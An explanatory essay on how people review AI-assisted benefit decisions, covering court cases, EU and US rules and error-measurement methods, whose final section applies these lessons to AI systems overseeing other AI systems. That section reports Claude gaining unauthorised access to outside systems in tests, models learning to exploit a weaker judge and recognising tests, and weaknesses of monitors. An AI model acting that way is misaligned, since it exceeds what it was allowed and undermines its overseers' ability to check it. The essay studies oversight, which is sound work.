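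Of the recommended remedies, deciding before seeing the AI's answer has some of the most direct support. In an experiment by Ujué Agudo and colleagues (2024), mistaken algorithmic advice influenced people less if they had already made their own judgement. But deciding first takes longer. In the Home Office pilot, reviewing an asylum interview took roughly 72 minutes without an AI summary and 49 with one. If caseworkers had to form a view from the full transcript first, that time saving would disappear. If they did so in a random tenth of cases, the average would rise only to about 51 minutes, but the other nine-tenths of claimants would not get the extra protection. For drafting tools, a quicker version would be for adjudicators to record the outcome and their main reason before they open the draft.

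Random full reviews are better for measuring errors than for preventing them. In a random sample of cases, a second adjudicator would decide from the whole file without seeing the AI's output or the first reviewer's decision. Comparing the two decisions and the AI's output would give estimates of $e$, $c$ and $f$, if the second adjudicator's decisions are reliable. If the tool errs in 10 percent of cases, 1,000 full reviews will uncover about 100 errors, enough to estimate the reviewers' catch rate to within about ten percentage points. If it errs in 2 percent, they will uncover only about 20, and the margin of error will more than double.

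The agency could solve this problem by planting errors in some of the AI's outputs, counting how many the reviewers catch, and removing the rest before any decision goes out. A hundred planted errors would give the same ten-point margin no matter how rare the tool's own errors are. Afane and colleagues showed how to make a particularly useful kind by deleting a critical fact from a complete case, although they used it to test AI models rather than people. The main risk is that planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, which would make the reviewers look better than they are. Planting errors might also keep reviewers attentive, but that would need a separate test in benefits work.

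Support for showing reviewers the sources is more mixed. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban recommend that staff see the raw information a claimant submitted alongside the AI's interpretation of it. This fits what happened in Allegheny County, where De-Arteaga and colleagues consider access to the original data a key reason for the workers' success. They could not vary that access, though, so they can't say how much it contributed. Links from an AI's statements to their sources would help less, because they don't show what the AI left out.

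Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban also want agencies to allow enough time for review, avoid rewarding speed, and add staff as the number of AI decisions grows. They warn that this will probably offset some of the hoped-for savings. If an agency can't review a tool's decisions in time, they suggest it consider presuming in the applicant's favour. This would protect people from delays and unchecked denials, but the agency would also pay some who don't qualify.

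They recommend that managers investigate if the override rate suddenly drops. A drop is a sensible warning sign, but managers would need full reviews or seeded errors to find out whether the tool had improved or staff had stopped checking. Training is less certain to help. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban cite research in which people struggled to judge the accuracy of algorithmic advice even after training, and they say it is not yet clear what good training would look like.

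Some errors shouldn't be left to reviewers. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban give the example of a system that regularly underestimates how much home care people with cerebral palsy need. Caseworkers could correct each assessment by hand, but some would miss the problem, and every new employee would have to learn about it. Someone with the authority to change the system should fix it instead. For that to happen, caseworkers need a way to report what they keep correcting, and a manager needs the time and technical help to look for the cause.

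## What do courts and lawmakers require of AI-assisted decisions?

A caseworker who keeps correcting the same software error may have no way to get the software fixed, but a court can sometimes order the agency to fix it. Judges have mostly relied on principles much older than AI, which require the government to tell people what it is doing and why, let them see the evidence, and give them a fair chance to object. European law also limits decisions made without real human involvement.

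### Notice of the change

Arkansas pays carers to help people with severe physical disabilities bathe, dress and eat. For about 17 years, a state nurse assessed each person and decided how many hours of care they needed. In January 2016, the state gave that decision to an algorithm. According to Chief Justice John Dan Kemp (2017) in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, the answers to a 286-question assessment placed each person in one of 23 tiers, which carried between 6 and 81 hours of care a week. Nurses could not move anyone to a different tier.

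Seven people sued, saying that the algorithm had cut their hours by an average of 43 percent. Louella Jones, who has cerebral palsy and multiple sclerosis, went from 40 hours a week to 19. She testified that she had gone without food and sat in soiled clothes. The plaintiffs said that the new system gave more hours to 43 percent of recipients and fewer to 47 percent, but argued that it did the most harm to people with the greatest needs.

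The courts ruled on how the state adopted the algorithm, not on whether the new hours were right. Arkansas law requires an agency to describe a new rule publicly before adopting it. In its notice, the state announced a merger of two programs and a pay increase for some services. The algorithm appeared only in the attached rules, in a 242-page packet, and the state told recipients by letter that they would "continue to receive the same services". The state Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting the seven plaintiffs. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services, the trial court barred the state in May 2018 from using the algorithm for anyone until it adopted the rule properly.

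A victory over notice may not last, because the agency can often announce the change again and carry on. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that the state issued an emergency rule and that the Supreme Court overturned a contempt finding against it, although Kemp wrote in dissent that the department seemed to have "circumvented" the trial court's order. The state later adopted a new rule through the proper process, and the trial court lifted its ban, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*. GAO's finding that the notice creating WISeR was legally a rule has the same weakness.

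### Reasons a person can use

Idaho sets an annual Medicaid budget for each adult with a developmental disability who lives at home or in the community. When it cut many of these budgets in 2011, it refused to disclose its formula, calling it a trade secret, according to ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*. The plaintiffs said they had lost as much as 42 percent of their benefits, Courthouse News reported. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that a notice must give the reasons for the intended action, according to Willamette Law Online's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015).

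The formula itself was simple:

$$\text{budget} = \text{constant} + \text{adjustment}_1 + \dots + \text{adjustment}_n$$

The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) rejected Idaho's notices because people couldn't work out the reason for a cut well enough to challenge it. Idaho had attached the software's calculation to the notices. For one plaintiff, the software started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age, and added $8,881.87 because of her living situation, before making other adjustments. But a list of this year's figures doesn't explain why the total is lower than last year's.

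The EU's Court of Justice made a similar distinction in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of how the assessment had used their data. Explaining how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complex formula would not.

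The ruling also stops companies from refusing to explain a decision simply by claiming trade secrecy. If a company says that an explanation would reveal protected information, it must give that information to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests and may decide that the customer should not see everything.

### Access to the system's workings

Reasons help only if someone can check them. In its *Partial Declaratory Judgment* (2016), the US District Court for the District of Idaho declared that anyone may inspect and copy the state's budget models, along with the software and data behind them. The state could withhold only information that identified participants or was legally privileged.

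The lawsuit had already shown how useful this access could be, because it revealed problems that participants could not have discovered from their own notices alone. Idaho started with the records of 3,512 participants, but many were plainly wrong or incomplete, and its statistical software could use only 733 of them to build the tool. One record contained a budget of $24 million. The state argued that the remaining sample was large enough, but the court replied that so many known errors suggested unknown ones and poor quality control.

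The leading European case on secrecy concerns System Risk Indication (SyRI), a Dutch system separate from the one in the childcare benefits affair. SyRI combined government records on matters such as work, taxes, benefits and debts to flag people who might be committing fraud. The government did not disclose the risk model or its indicators, and it did not automatically tell people when the system flagged them. In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law authorising SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights.

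The court accepted that preventing fraud was a legitimate aim. But because the government kept the model secret, neither the court nor the people affected could check whether the intrusion was justified, or whether the system discriminated against poor or immigrant neighbourhoods. The government did not appeal, and the ruling ended the use of SyRI. The judges put the burden of making the model checkable on the government, without finding that the model was inaccurate. This matters because claimants can rarely prove that a secret system is wrong.

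### A fair chance to contest

Idaho participants who appealed their budgets first had to persuade a manager that they needed more money for "health and safety", a phrase that no regulation defined. If the manager refused, participants received no reasons. Almost 39 percent of participants had no legal guardian, and for many appeals the state paid no one specifically to help.

The state also barred participants from using the assessment booklet at hearings to prove a mistake, though they could look at some of the answers in it. Assessors used this copyrighted booklet to score each person's abilities and behaviour, then copied the scores by hand onto worksheets. A few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. The court found this ban unconstitutional. Idaho later considered a different assessment whose publisher also restricted access to the manual. Another judge ruled that withholding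 the manual throughout the process "defies logic", according to the ACLU of Idaho.

The most important part of the 2016 ruling concerned the tool's accuracy. State officials estimated that the tool gave 10 to 15 percent of participants too little money, but nobody had checked how many budgets were too low. Under an earlier form of human reconsideration, which Idaho later abolished, 62 percent of the reconsidered budgets increased. That isn't the tool's overall error rate, because people whose budgets were too low had the most reason to request reconsideration. But the figure and the lack of testing helped persuade the court that the tool was unreliable enough to violate due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. The court ordered the state to plan improvements and regular tests.

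Most rulings do not go this far. Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluation as Due Process* that the federal case over false fraud findings in Michigan focused largely on the wording of notices and the opportunities to appeal. They argue that the usual constitutional test already implies a duty to evaluate AI. Under that test, from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a court weighs three factors: the person's interest; the risk of a wrongful loss and the value of extra safeguards; and the government's interest, including cost. An agency that has never measured its tool's errors can't say much about the second factor. *K.W.* supports their argument, but it is a district court decision and doesn't bind other courts.

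The Idaho case also shows that a court can take years to change a system. According to the ACLU of Idaho, which represents the plaintiffs, the parties settled in 2016, but the state had still not introduced a fair replacement by 2024, when the court appointed a special master to speed up the work.

### Does access to evidence win cases?

In the resolved disputes that Stewart studied, challengers with access to evidence about a system nearly always won, and those without it nearly always lost. He also compared access with the quality of the explanation they had received.

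| Explanation received | Wins with access to evidence | Wins without access |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 34 of 36 | 0 of 4 |
| Partial | 34 of 37 | 1 of 5 |
| None | 33 of 35 | 0 of 4 |

Detailed explanations made no visible difference in either group, which supports Stewart's view that being told why a system made a decision differs from being able to challenge it. However, the groups without access are tiny, and the paper's tables give slightly different counts of how many of those cases failed.

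The bigger problem is selection. Lawyers may turn down clients who can't get evidence, and drop cases when the evidence turns out to be weak. Companies that expect embarrassing disclosures may settle. Judges may be more willing to order disclosure in cases that already look strong. Any of these could produce a high success rate among cases with access to evidence, even if access did little to help.

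Stewart's classification of cases adds to the problem. In borderline cases, he recorded partial access if the challengers could make specific, testable claims about the system, and no access if their claims remained general. People with specific claims probably have stronger cases regardless of access. One researcher did all the coding, and 17 of the 28 cases without access were still unresolved. We can't estimate from the study how many more people would win if agencies had to open their systems.

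Stewart proposes letting people test a system with up to 50 altered versions of their own data. An Idaho participant could change "assistance" to "total support" in the field for using the toilet and see how their budget changed. This goes further than *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, because the claimant rather than the organisation would choose what to vary. Such a test could show that a disputed answer had cost someone thousands of dollars, but it wouldn't establish which answer was correct.

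### When a score counts as the decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based "solely" on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The Court of Justice's *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023 made it much harder for an organisation to avoid this rule by having an employee approve each result.

SCHUFA is a German credit bureau that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. When she asked SCHUFA about the score, the company told her what it was and described its method in general terms, but withheld the details, saying they were trade secrets. It also argued that it had made no decision, because the bank chose whether to lend.

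The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to lend. Otherwise people couldn't get an explanation of their score, because SCHUFA would say that the decision was the bank's, and the bank couldn't explain how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused almost every consumer loan application from people with poor scores.

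The ruling matters for agencies because it is based on how people use a score rather than on who signs the letter. Suppose caseworkers receive a fraud score and stop benefits in 98 of every 100 cases marked high-risk. A claimant could argue that the score is the decision, even though a caseworker handled every file. The agency could reply that the caseworkers examined the evidence and the score was usually right. The low override rate can't settle the dispute because it is consistent with both explanations. The agency would need evidence of what caseworkers do when the score is wrong.

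Such scores can still be lawful after *SCHUFA*. The GDPR allows automated decisions with explicit consent, when they are necessary for a contract, or when a law authorises them and provides safeguards. The court left it to the German court to examine whether German law met that last condition. It also didn't settle how the rule applies to a language model's summary, which could determine the outcome of an asylum claim by leaving out the best evidence for it, even without a score or a recommendation.

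### Decisions reserved for civil servants

US benefits law has its own requirement for human involvement, which predates computers. Soon after Congress created unemployment insurance in 1935, people reported long payment delays and states giving jobs to political supporters. In 1939 Congress required states to hire staff on merit. In 1977 it added a similar rule for staff who certify food stamp applicants. These merit staffing rules were meant to give claimants competent officials who didn't owe their jobs to a politician.

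Ho and colleagues show that the rules fit modern software badly. In 2021 the Department of Labor told states that merit staff must analyse the facts of a claim, decide eligibility and advise claimants about it. It also said that automated systems may not decide fraud. Read strictly, this could prohibit end-to-end automation and even a chatbot that answers a claimant's question about eligibility. Yet in its 2012 handbook, the department acknowledges that some states decide certain issues automatically, and accepts this if the facts can "lead to only one conclusion".

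Food stamp guidance is no clearer. A study commissioned by the Department of Agriculture concluded that a merit employee must make the final decision on every case, although the regulation it cited doesn't use those words. The department's newer guidance on advanced automation says little about merit staffing and mainly requires states to report major changes.

During the pandemic, states had to choose between deciding unemployment claims on time and following uncertain staffing rules. Claims rose to as much as 33 times their normal level. One state estimated that it needed at least three times as many staff, but its workforce grew by only 42 percent. Ho and colleagues argue that merit staffing rules protect important values but can also block tools that would serve claimants better. They note that hiring on merit doesn't guarantee good decisions, since barely half of states meet federal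 quality standards for them.

They are especially critical of rules that require a person only at the final step. Such a rule leaves officials checking software they had no part in designing and gives the agency less reason to find out whether the software works. They want merit staff to help design and test the tools, monitor them, and handle exceptions.

Their proposed reading of the law is less convincing. They suggest that the facts "lead to only one conclusion" whenever testing shows that AI-assisted decisions are more accurate, for example with an error rate of 15 percent instead of 25 percent. But the handbook refers to the facts of a claimant's case, not a tool's average performance. A claim can have two reasonable outcomes even if the tool is usually right. If Congress or the department wants to allow such tools, changing the rule would be safer.

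### Current US and EU rules

The main US federal guidance is M-25-21, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office. It directs agencies to "accelerate the Federal use of AI" (Caputo, 2026, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*). For high-impact uses, it also requires them to test the AI before deployment, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train the people who use it, and provide human oversight. People affected should have access to human review and an appeal where appropriate. Agencies had a year to put these practices in place, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive them.

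The memorandum's "principal basis" test for a high-impact use resembles the one in *SCHUFA*, but the agency makes the first judgement about how much its staff rely on a tool. The memorandum also doesn't cover tools that states adopt for their own programs, such as Idaho's. Congress sometimes sets rules for a single program, though the PACT Act's wording left VA room to keep automating some survivors' benefits.

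The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk when public authorities use it to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The developer must manage risks, document the system, and design it so that people can oversee it. The agency must keep logs, tell people that it is using the system, assess the effects on their fundamental rights, and assign trained overseers with the authority to intervene. People can ask for an explanation of the AI's role in a decision that significantly affects them. The developer must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, though awareness alone may not make them catch more errors.

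The act exempts certain systems from most of these duties if they perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and do not profile people. An agency might argue that a tool that summarises files is preparatory, even if caseworkers rely heavily on the summary.

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them because the technical standards that developers need were late. For uses such as benefits, the duties would apply from December 2027 at the latest. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions do not depend on that timetable.

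### Should people have a right to a human decision?

A person can consider facts that a form has no field for. An Arkansas nurse who found that someone needed an unusual amount of help could once give them more hours of care, but under the algorithm could only record the answers. Many people also think someone should take personal responsibility for a decision to cut off care or accuse a claimant of fraud.

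Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, challenged this view in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He argued that people can be as opaque and biased as machines, and that the reasons they give may not be the real causes of their decisions. Letting people override an accurate system can also make the final decisions less accurate. He suggested that a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", made by a system held to standards of accuracy and fairness, might protect people better.

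Human administration can also violate claimants' rights. Ho and colleagues describe a Missouri case in which people lost food stamps because the agency had too few staff to give them the interviews they needed. A federal court ordered monitoring of the agency's performance. In Arkansas, the federal Medicaid agency objected to returning to the nurses' judgement. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, it wrote that it would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion".

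Caputo adds an argument about oversight. An agency can often reuse one evaluation of a central AI system across many decisions, so the cost of oversight may grow more slowly than the caseload. Thousands of officials, by contrast, each have their own habits. Suppose an agency wants to estimate an error rate of about 10 percent to within three percentage points. It needs to review about

$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.10 \times 0.90}{0.03^2} \approx 384$$

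decisions. That is enough for one system, but measuring 1,000 officials individually would take about 384,000 reviews. The advantage disappears if the agency only wants the officials' average error rate, since 384 randomly chosen decisions would do for that too. But an average doesn't tell a claimant whether their own adjudicator is unusually harsh.

A faulty central system can also harm far more people than one harsh official, whose decisions affect a single caseload. Robodebt applied the same unlawful method to hundreds of thousands of people. To catch a fault that affects only some groups, an agency would need a large enough sample of each important group. An evaluation may also no longer apply after the developer updates the model. Caputo would require agencies to document each system and its versions, and to go through a new legal process when an update effectively changes the rule the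 system applies.

He also proposes that courts defer to agencies that have properly audited their AI. That would give agencies a reason to test it, but a court would have to check that the audit did not rely on a narrow definition of error like the one the Board of Veterans' Appeals used.

Huq's critique is strongest against a right to a human signature on every decision, which may add little protection. It is weaker against a right to have a person reconsider a case when the system has missed something, because even a well-tested system will sometimes be used on cases with facts its designers didn't expect. Idaho did not fully provide either testing or reconsideration. It never measured how many of the tool's budgets were too low, and it abolished the reconsideration process that had raised many of them.

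## Which lessons carry over to AI assistants that oversee AI systems?

The agencies described so far used software to help decide cases about people. AI companies now use software to check the work of their AI models, because the models produce more than staff can read. This is part of scalable oversight, a term that covers two problems. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites a 2016 definition by Amodei and colleagues, about using limited human oversight effectively, and a 2022 definition by Bowman and colleagues, about supervising systems that may outperform people at the task.

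Agencies have decades of experience with volume, which the first definition concerns, but much less with difficulty, which the second concerns. An experienced adjudicator with enough time can usually understand a colleague's decision on a benefit claim, even if they disagree about the outcome.

### Three uses of an oversight assistant

An oversight assistant can point out possible errors in an answer for a person to consider. It can summarise a long record of activity, such as the hundreds of steps an AI agent took to write a program. It can also watch activity as it happens and flag conduct that needs human attention.

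| Use | Closest counterpart in adjudication | Match | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticising an answer | Social Security's Insight software | Fairly close | Insight checks decisions against written policy, which many AI tasks lack |
| Summarising long activity | The Home Office's interview summaries | Close | The AI system under review may have written part of the record |
| Flagging conduct | Allegheny County's risk scores | Loose | An AI system may adapt to the check |

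A more elaborate form of criticism is debate, in which two AI models argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker model decides between them. It resembles an unemployment hearing where both the claimant and the former employer speak. *Comprehension Audits* reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production. Simpler assistants are already widely used, especially to review code.

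### Test the person and the assistant together

An assistant that does well on its own may not help the person who uses it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked 192 people difficult questions with two possible answers. GPT-4 answered 75 percent of the questions correctly, and participants knew it was usually but not always right. Half read GPT-4's arguments for both answers before talking to it, and the rest went straight to the conversation.

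Reading both arguments improved accuracy when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. The review formula shows how this can happen. Of 100 such questions, the model gets 25 wrong. If people who read both arguments correct three more of those errors but also abandon three more of the 75 right answers, overall accuracy stays the same.

In a second study, people checked GPT-4's long answers by doing research online, and one group also received the model's guidance on how to check its claims. Both groups became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

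*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested a fact-checking assistant on examples where the model's confidence was low, which are the cases an agency would most want a person to handle. On the examples the assistant got wrong, people did worse when they saw its verdict, evidence and reasoning than when they had no assistance (p < 0.001). An assistant that withheld its verdict might do less damage, just as it helps to decide a case before seeing the software's answer.

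Bowman and colleagues had earlier found that people talking to a language model did better than either people or models alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. They suspect that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise deferred to the model, a strategy that works only while people know things the model doesn't.

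Debate has produced better results for human judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 took opposite sides, and each had three turns of up to 100 words. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, accuracy did not clearly change (51.3 to 48.8 percent).

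Hearing both sides helped, but 57.6 percent isn't far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. The single adviser was also a weak comparison because it had to defend the wrong answer half the time. A good model that could choose its own answer would be right more often, so people who simply believed it might do better than the debate judges. Recchia and colleagues recommend comparing oversight methods with this kind of deference.

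The result also depends on which model is the judge. After reading debates, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85 to 79 percent, though the fall could be due to chance (p = 0.07). A company that replaces the judge therefore needs to test the new combination. Similarly, an agency can't assume that a tool tested with experienced adjudicators will help new ones. The experiments strongly support this first lesson.

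### Have an outsider audit the assistant

Anthropic, which makes Claude, monitors how its models behave when its own staff use them. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, it argued that misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, posed little risk of catastrophic harm, partly because monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on the safeguards and the training meant to align the models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect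 a higher risk.

The reviewers had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public report, and these led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If they are right, someone who read only the public report would have trusted the monitoring too much. VA's inspector general found something similar when it examined summary sheets that VA had rated 100 percent accurate.

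METR's review was much more limited than that audit. VA's auditors read the sheets and decisions, while METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and did not test the monitoring on a sample of the models' activity. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, although it made no redactions.

METR has since had much better access, but it can't publish everything it sees. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help competitors. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but outsiders can't fully check the reasoning behind them.

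In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR isn't independent enough. Some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees, and Anthropic can revoke its authority.

METR's record is some evidence that it doesn't simply approve what Anthropic writes. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the models in an earlier risk report posed very little risk of automating research catastrophically, but said that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to show it. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the newer models' risk was low but that they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. None of this answers Gyges's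 point about authority, because Anthropic could still shut METR out after an unwelcome report, which VA can't do to its inspector general.

AI auditors also lack an agreed standard, whereas VA's auditors could compare a letter with the law and see what was missing. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't make standardised claims about risk that outsiders can easily verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. The case for outside audits carries over from government, but for now the audits will be less conclusive.

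### Look for what the assistant left out

A search of Anthropic's records shows how an AI assistant can miss evidence. In 2026, the company scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It relied on an AI agent's search so that it could disclose any incidents quickly. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company identified three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

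The search had missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic staff found them in August while assembling records that METR, an outside evaluator, needed. The transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, which checking the three reported incidents more carefully wouldn't have revealed.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2 percent, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

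This is reassuring, but four known incidents are too few to show that the search rarely misses anything. Even if it missed 30 percent of such incidents, it would find all four about 24 percent of the time ($0.7^4 \approx 0.24$). Planting many artificial incidents among the transcripts would give a better estimate of the miss rate.

People who supervise AI agents directly also have trouble noticing what is missing. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) observed 36 participants overseeing agents. The participants ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. They were about equally confident in every task, although their success at detecting defects varied greatly.

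A better display may not stop people from missing errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. With the existing display, which listed the agent's steps with summaries, participants missed small but important errors. With a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, participants found errors faster and reported more confidence, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

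*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) offers a way to test for omissions. Its software tasks include requirements that are missing from the finished work and substitutions that silently change the code's meaning. Researchers can count how many of these a person or assistant notices.

### Don't reward the assistant for the number of problems it raises

Like Medicare's WISeR vendors, an AI critic could have an incentive to find fault if its developers rewarded it for raising as many problems as possible.

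In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), contractors inserted bugs into code and then rated critiques of that code. Longer critiques that covered many points typically scored higher for completeness and for including the inserted bug, so the contractors also recorded whether a critique contained invented bugs or trivial complaints.

Suppose two critics each review 100 programs, each with one serious bug. The first catches 90 of the bugs but raises 20 problems per program, while the second catches 80 and raises only two per program. With the first critic, a person has to read 2,000 comments instead of 200 to find ten more bugs. A hurried reader may start ignoring the comments and miss more bugs than before.

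After trying several existing AI code review tools, the internet company Cloudflare gave a language model its code changes and asked it to find bugs. sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare — Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) reports that the model produced many vague suggestions and invented errors. Cloudflare then switched to several specialised reviewers and limited the number of comments. In its first 30 days, the new system completed 131,246 reviews and raised 159,103 findings, about 1.2 per review.

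OpenAI made a similar choice for its code reviewer, preferring fewer false alarms to catching every bug, according to ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex*. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which reviews more than 100,000 outside code changes a day. OpenAI's programmers changed their code in response to 52.7 percent of its comments.

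These companies' experience supports the lesson, but neither set of figures comes from a controlled comparison of reviewers with different incentives. The 52.7 percent figure also doesn't account for bugs the reviewer missed, and the evidence on Insight has the same gap.

Rewarding an assistant for staying quiet would be just as risky. OpenAI's Auto-review decides whether a coding agent may take actions that would otherwise need a person's approval. OpenAI reports that sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review, and that it approves around 99 percent of the actions it reviews. Either an excellent reviewer or one that approves almost anything could produce those numbers. Its performance on a difficult safety test is more informative, since it would have rejected at least one action in 96.1 percent of the problem cases. OpenAI also warns that the tool doesn't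 guarantee security.

A fair score would combine the share of planted errors an assistant catches with the number of false alarms it raises on sound work, so that it could not score well by commenting on everything or approving everything.

### Two checks may miss the same errors

AI companies often add a second check to catch what the first one misses. Suppose that each check misses 20 percent of errors. If they fail independently, both will miss

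$$0.20 \times 0.20 = 0.04,$$

or 4 percent of errors. If they miss exactly the same errors, the second check adds nothing and 20 percent still get through. Out of 1,000 errors, that is 200 instead of 40.

Most pairs of checks will be somewhere in between. If each misses a share $m$ of errors and the correlation between their misses is $\rho$, the share that both miss is

$$m^2 + \rho\, m(1-m).$$

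If each check misses 20 percent of errors ($m = 0.20$) and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 12 percent of errors get past both checks, three times as many as if the checks were independent.

When two language models both get a question wrong, they often give the same answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found this when it compared 349 models on one set of questions and 71 on another. More accurate models shared more of their errors. One pair of models from different companies gave the same wrong answer to more than 99 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Buying a second model from another supplier to check the first therefore doesn't guarantee an independent check.

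*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors can weaken a majority vote. When models answered a legal question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, but the vote did not reveal which one. If 15 models were each right 80 percent of the time and made errors independently, a majority would be right about 99.6 percent of the time.

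The 87 percent figure can't simply replace $\rho$ in the formula. It describes which wrong answer the models chose, whereas two checks can fail together even if they make different mistakes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that includes how often models fail together:

$$\frac{\text{pairs of answers that are wrong in the same way}}{\text{pairs with at least one wrong answer}}$$

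Before relying on a second AI check, a company could calculate how often both checks make the same mistake, as a share of the cases where at least one is wrong. If two models each err 20 percent of the time and fail independently, both are wrong in 4 percent of cases and at least one is wrong in 36 percent, so the share can't exceed about 11 percent. If they always make identical mistakes, it is 100 percent.

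Some companies use closely related models to do work and to review it. In a talk about OpenAI's code reviewer, Trębacz (2025) explained that the reviewer and the system that writes the code are part of the same model. The reviewer can still catch careless mistakes, as people do when they reread their own work, but it is less likely to catch mistakes that come from assumptions built into that model.

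Giving a critic less history can help it catch errors. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes an AI system for solving open mathematical problems that uses critics to check proposed proofs. On one problem, a critic that had seen earlier attempts accepted an incomplete solution at seven different points, while a fresh critic rejected it every time. This evidence comes from only one problem, but using a fresh critic is an easy precaution.

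People who use the same assistant may also make less independent judgments. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a small study in which four reviewers rated a research paper using the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the original ratings were 3, 6, 6 and 8. With so few people, the difference could be due to chance. But if the shared critique caused the agreement, it removed the disagreement that was a sign that the paper needed a closer look.

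### Where the comparison with adjudication fails

An AI system may adapt to its overseer much more than an official does. Patent examiners respond to how their office counts their work, but developers can train an AI system directly on its overseer's verdicts. The system may then learn to satisfy the overseer instead of doing the task well. Carro and colleagues cite an experiment in which training with a weaker AI judge made models more accurate at mathematics but also taught them to exploit the judge. Models may also behave differently in tests. Anthropic's risk report lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

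The work may also be too difficult for the reviewer. In the ProofCouncil experiment, a critic accepted a proof that human referees later rejected. Another model, GPT-5.5 Pro, partly identified the weak point but asked only for minor revisions. It recognised how serious the gap was after seeing a human solution, which would not be available for an unsolved problem. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites research on four oversight games in which overseers succeeded less often as the system they were checking became stronger. More time or a smaller caseload would help an overworked adjudicator, but might not help a reviewer who finds the work too difficult.

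AI agents may cause harm before anyone can appeal. An agency can often repay a wrongly denied benefit, although repayment can't make up for everything people lost while waiting. But an AI agent can delete data or break into another company's computers within minutes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise agents while they work, because reviewing the output can't reliably catch such errors. Adjudication offers little evidence on this kind of supervision, since its main checks happen before a decision goes out or after someone objects.

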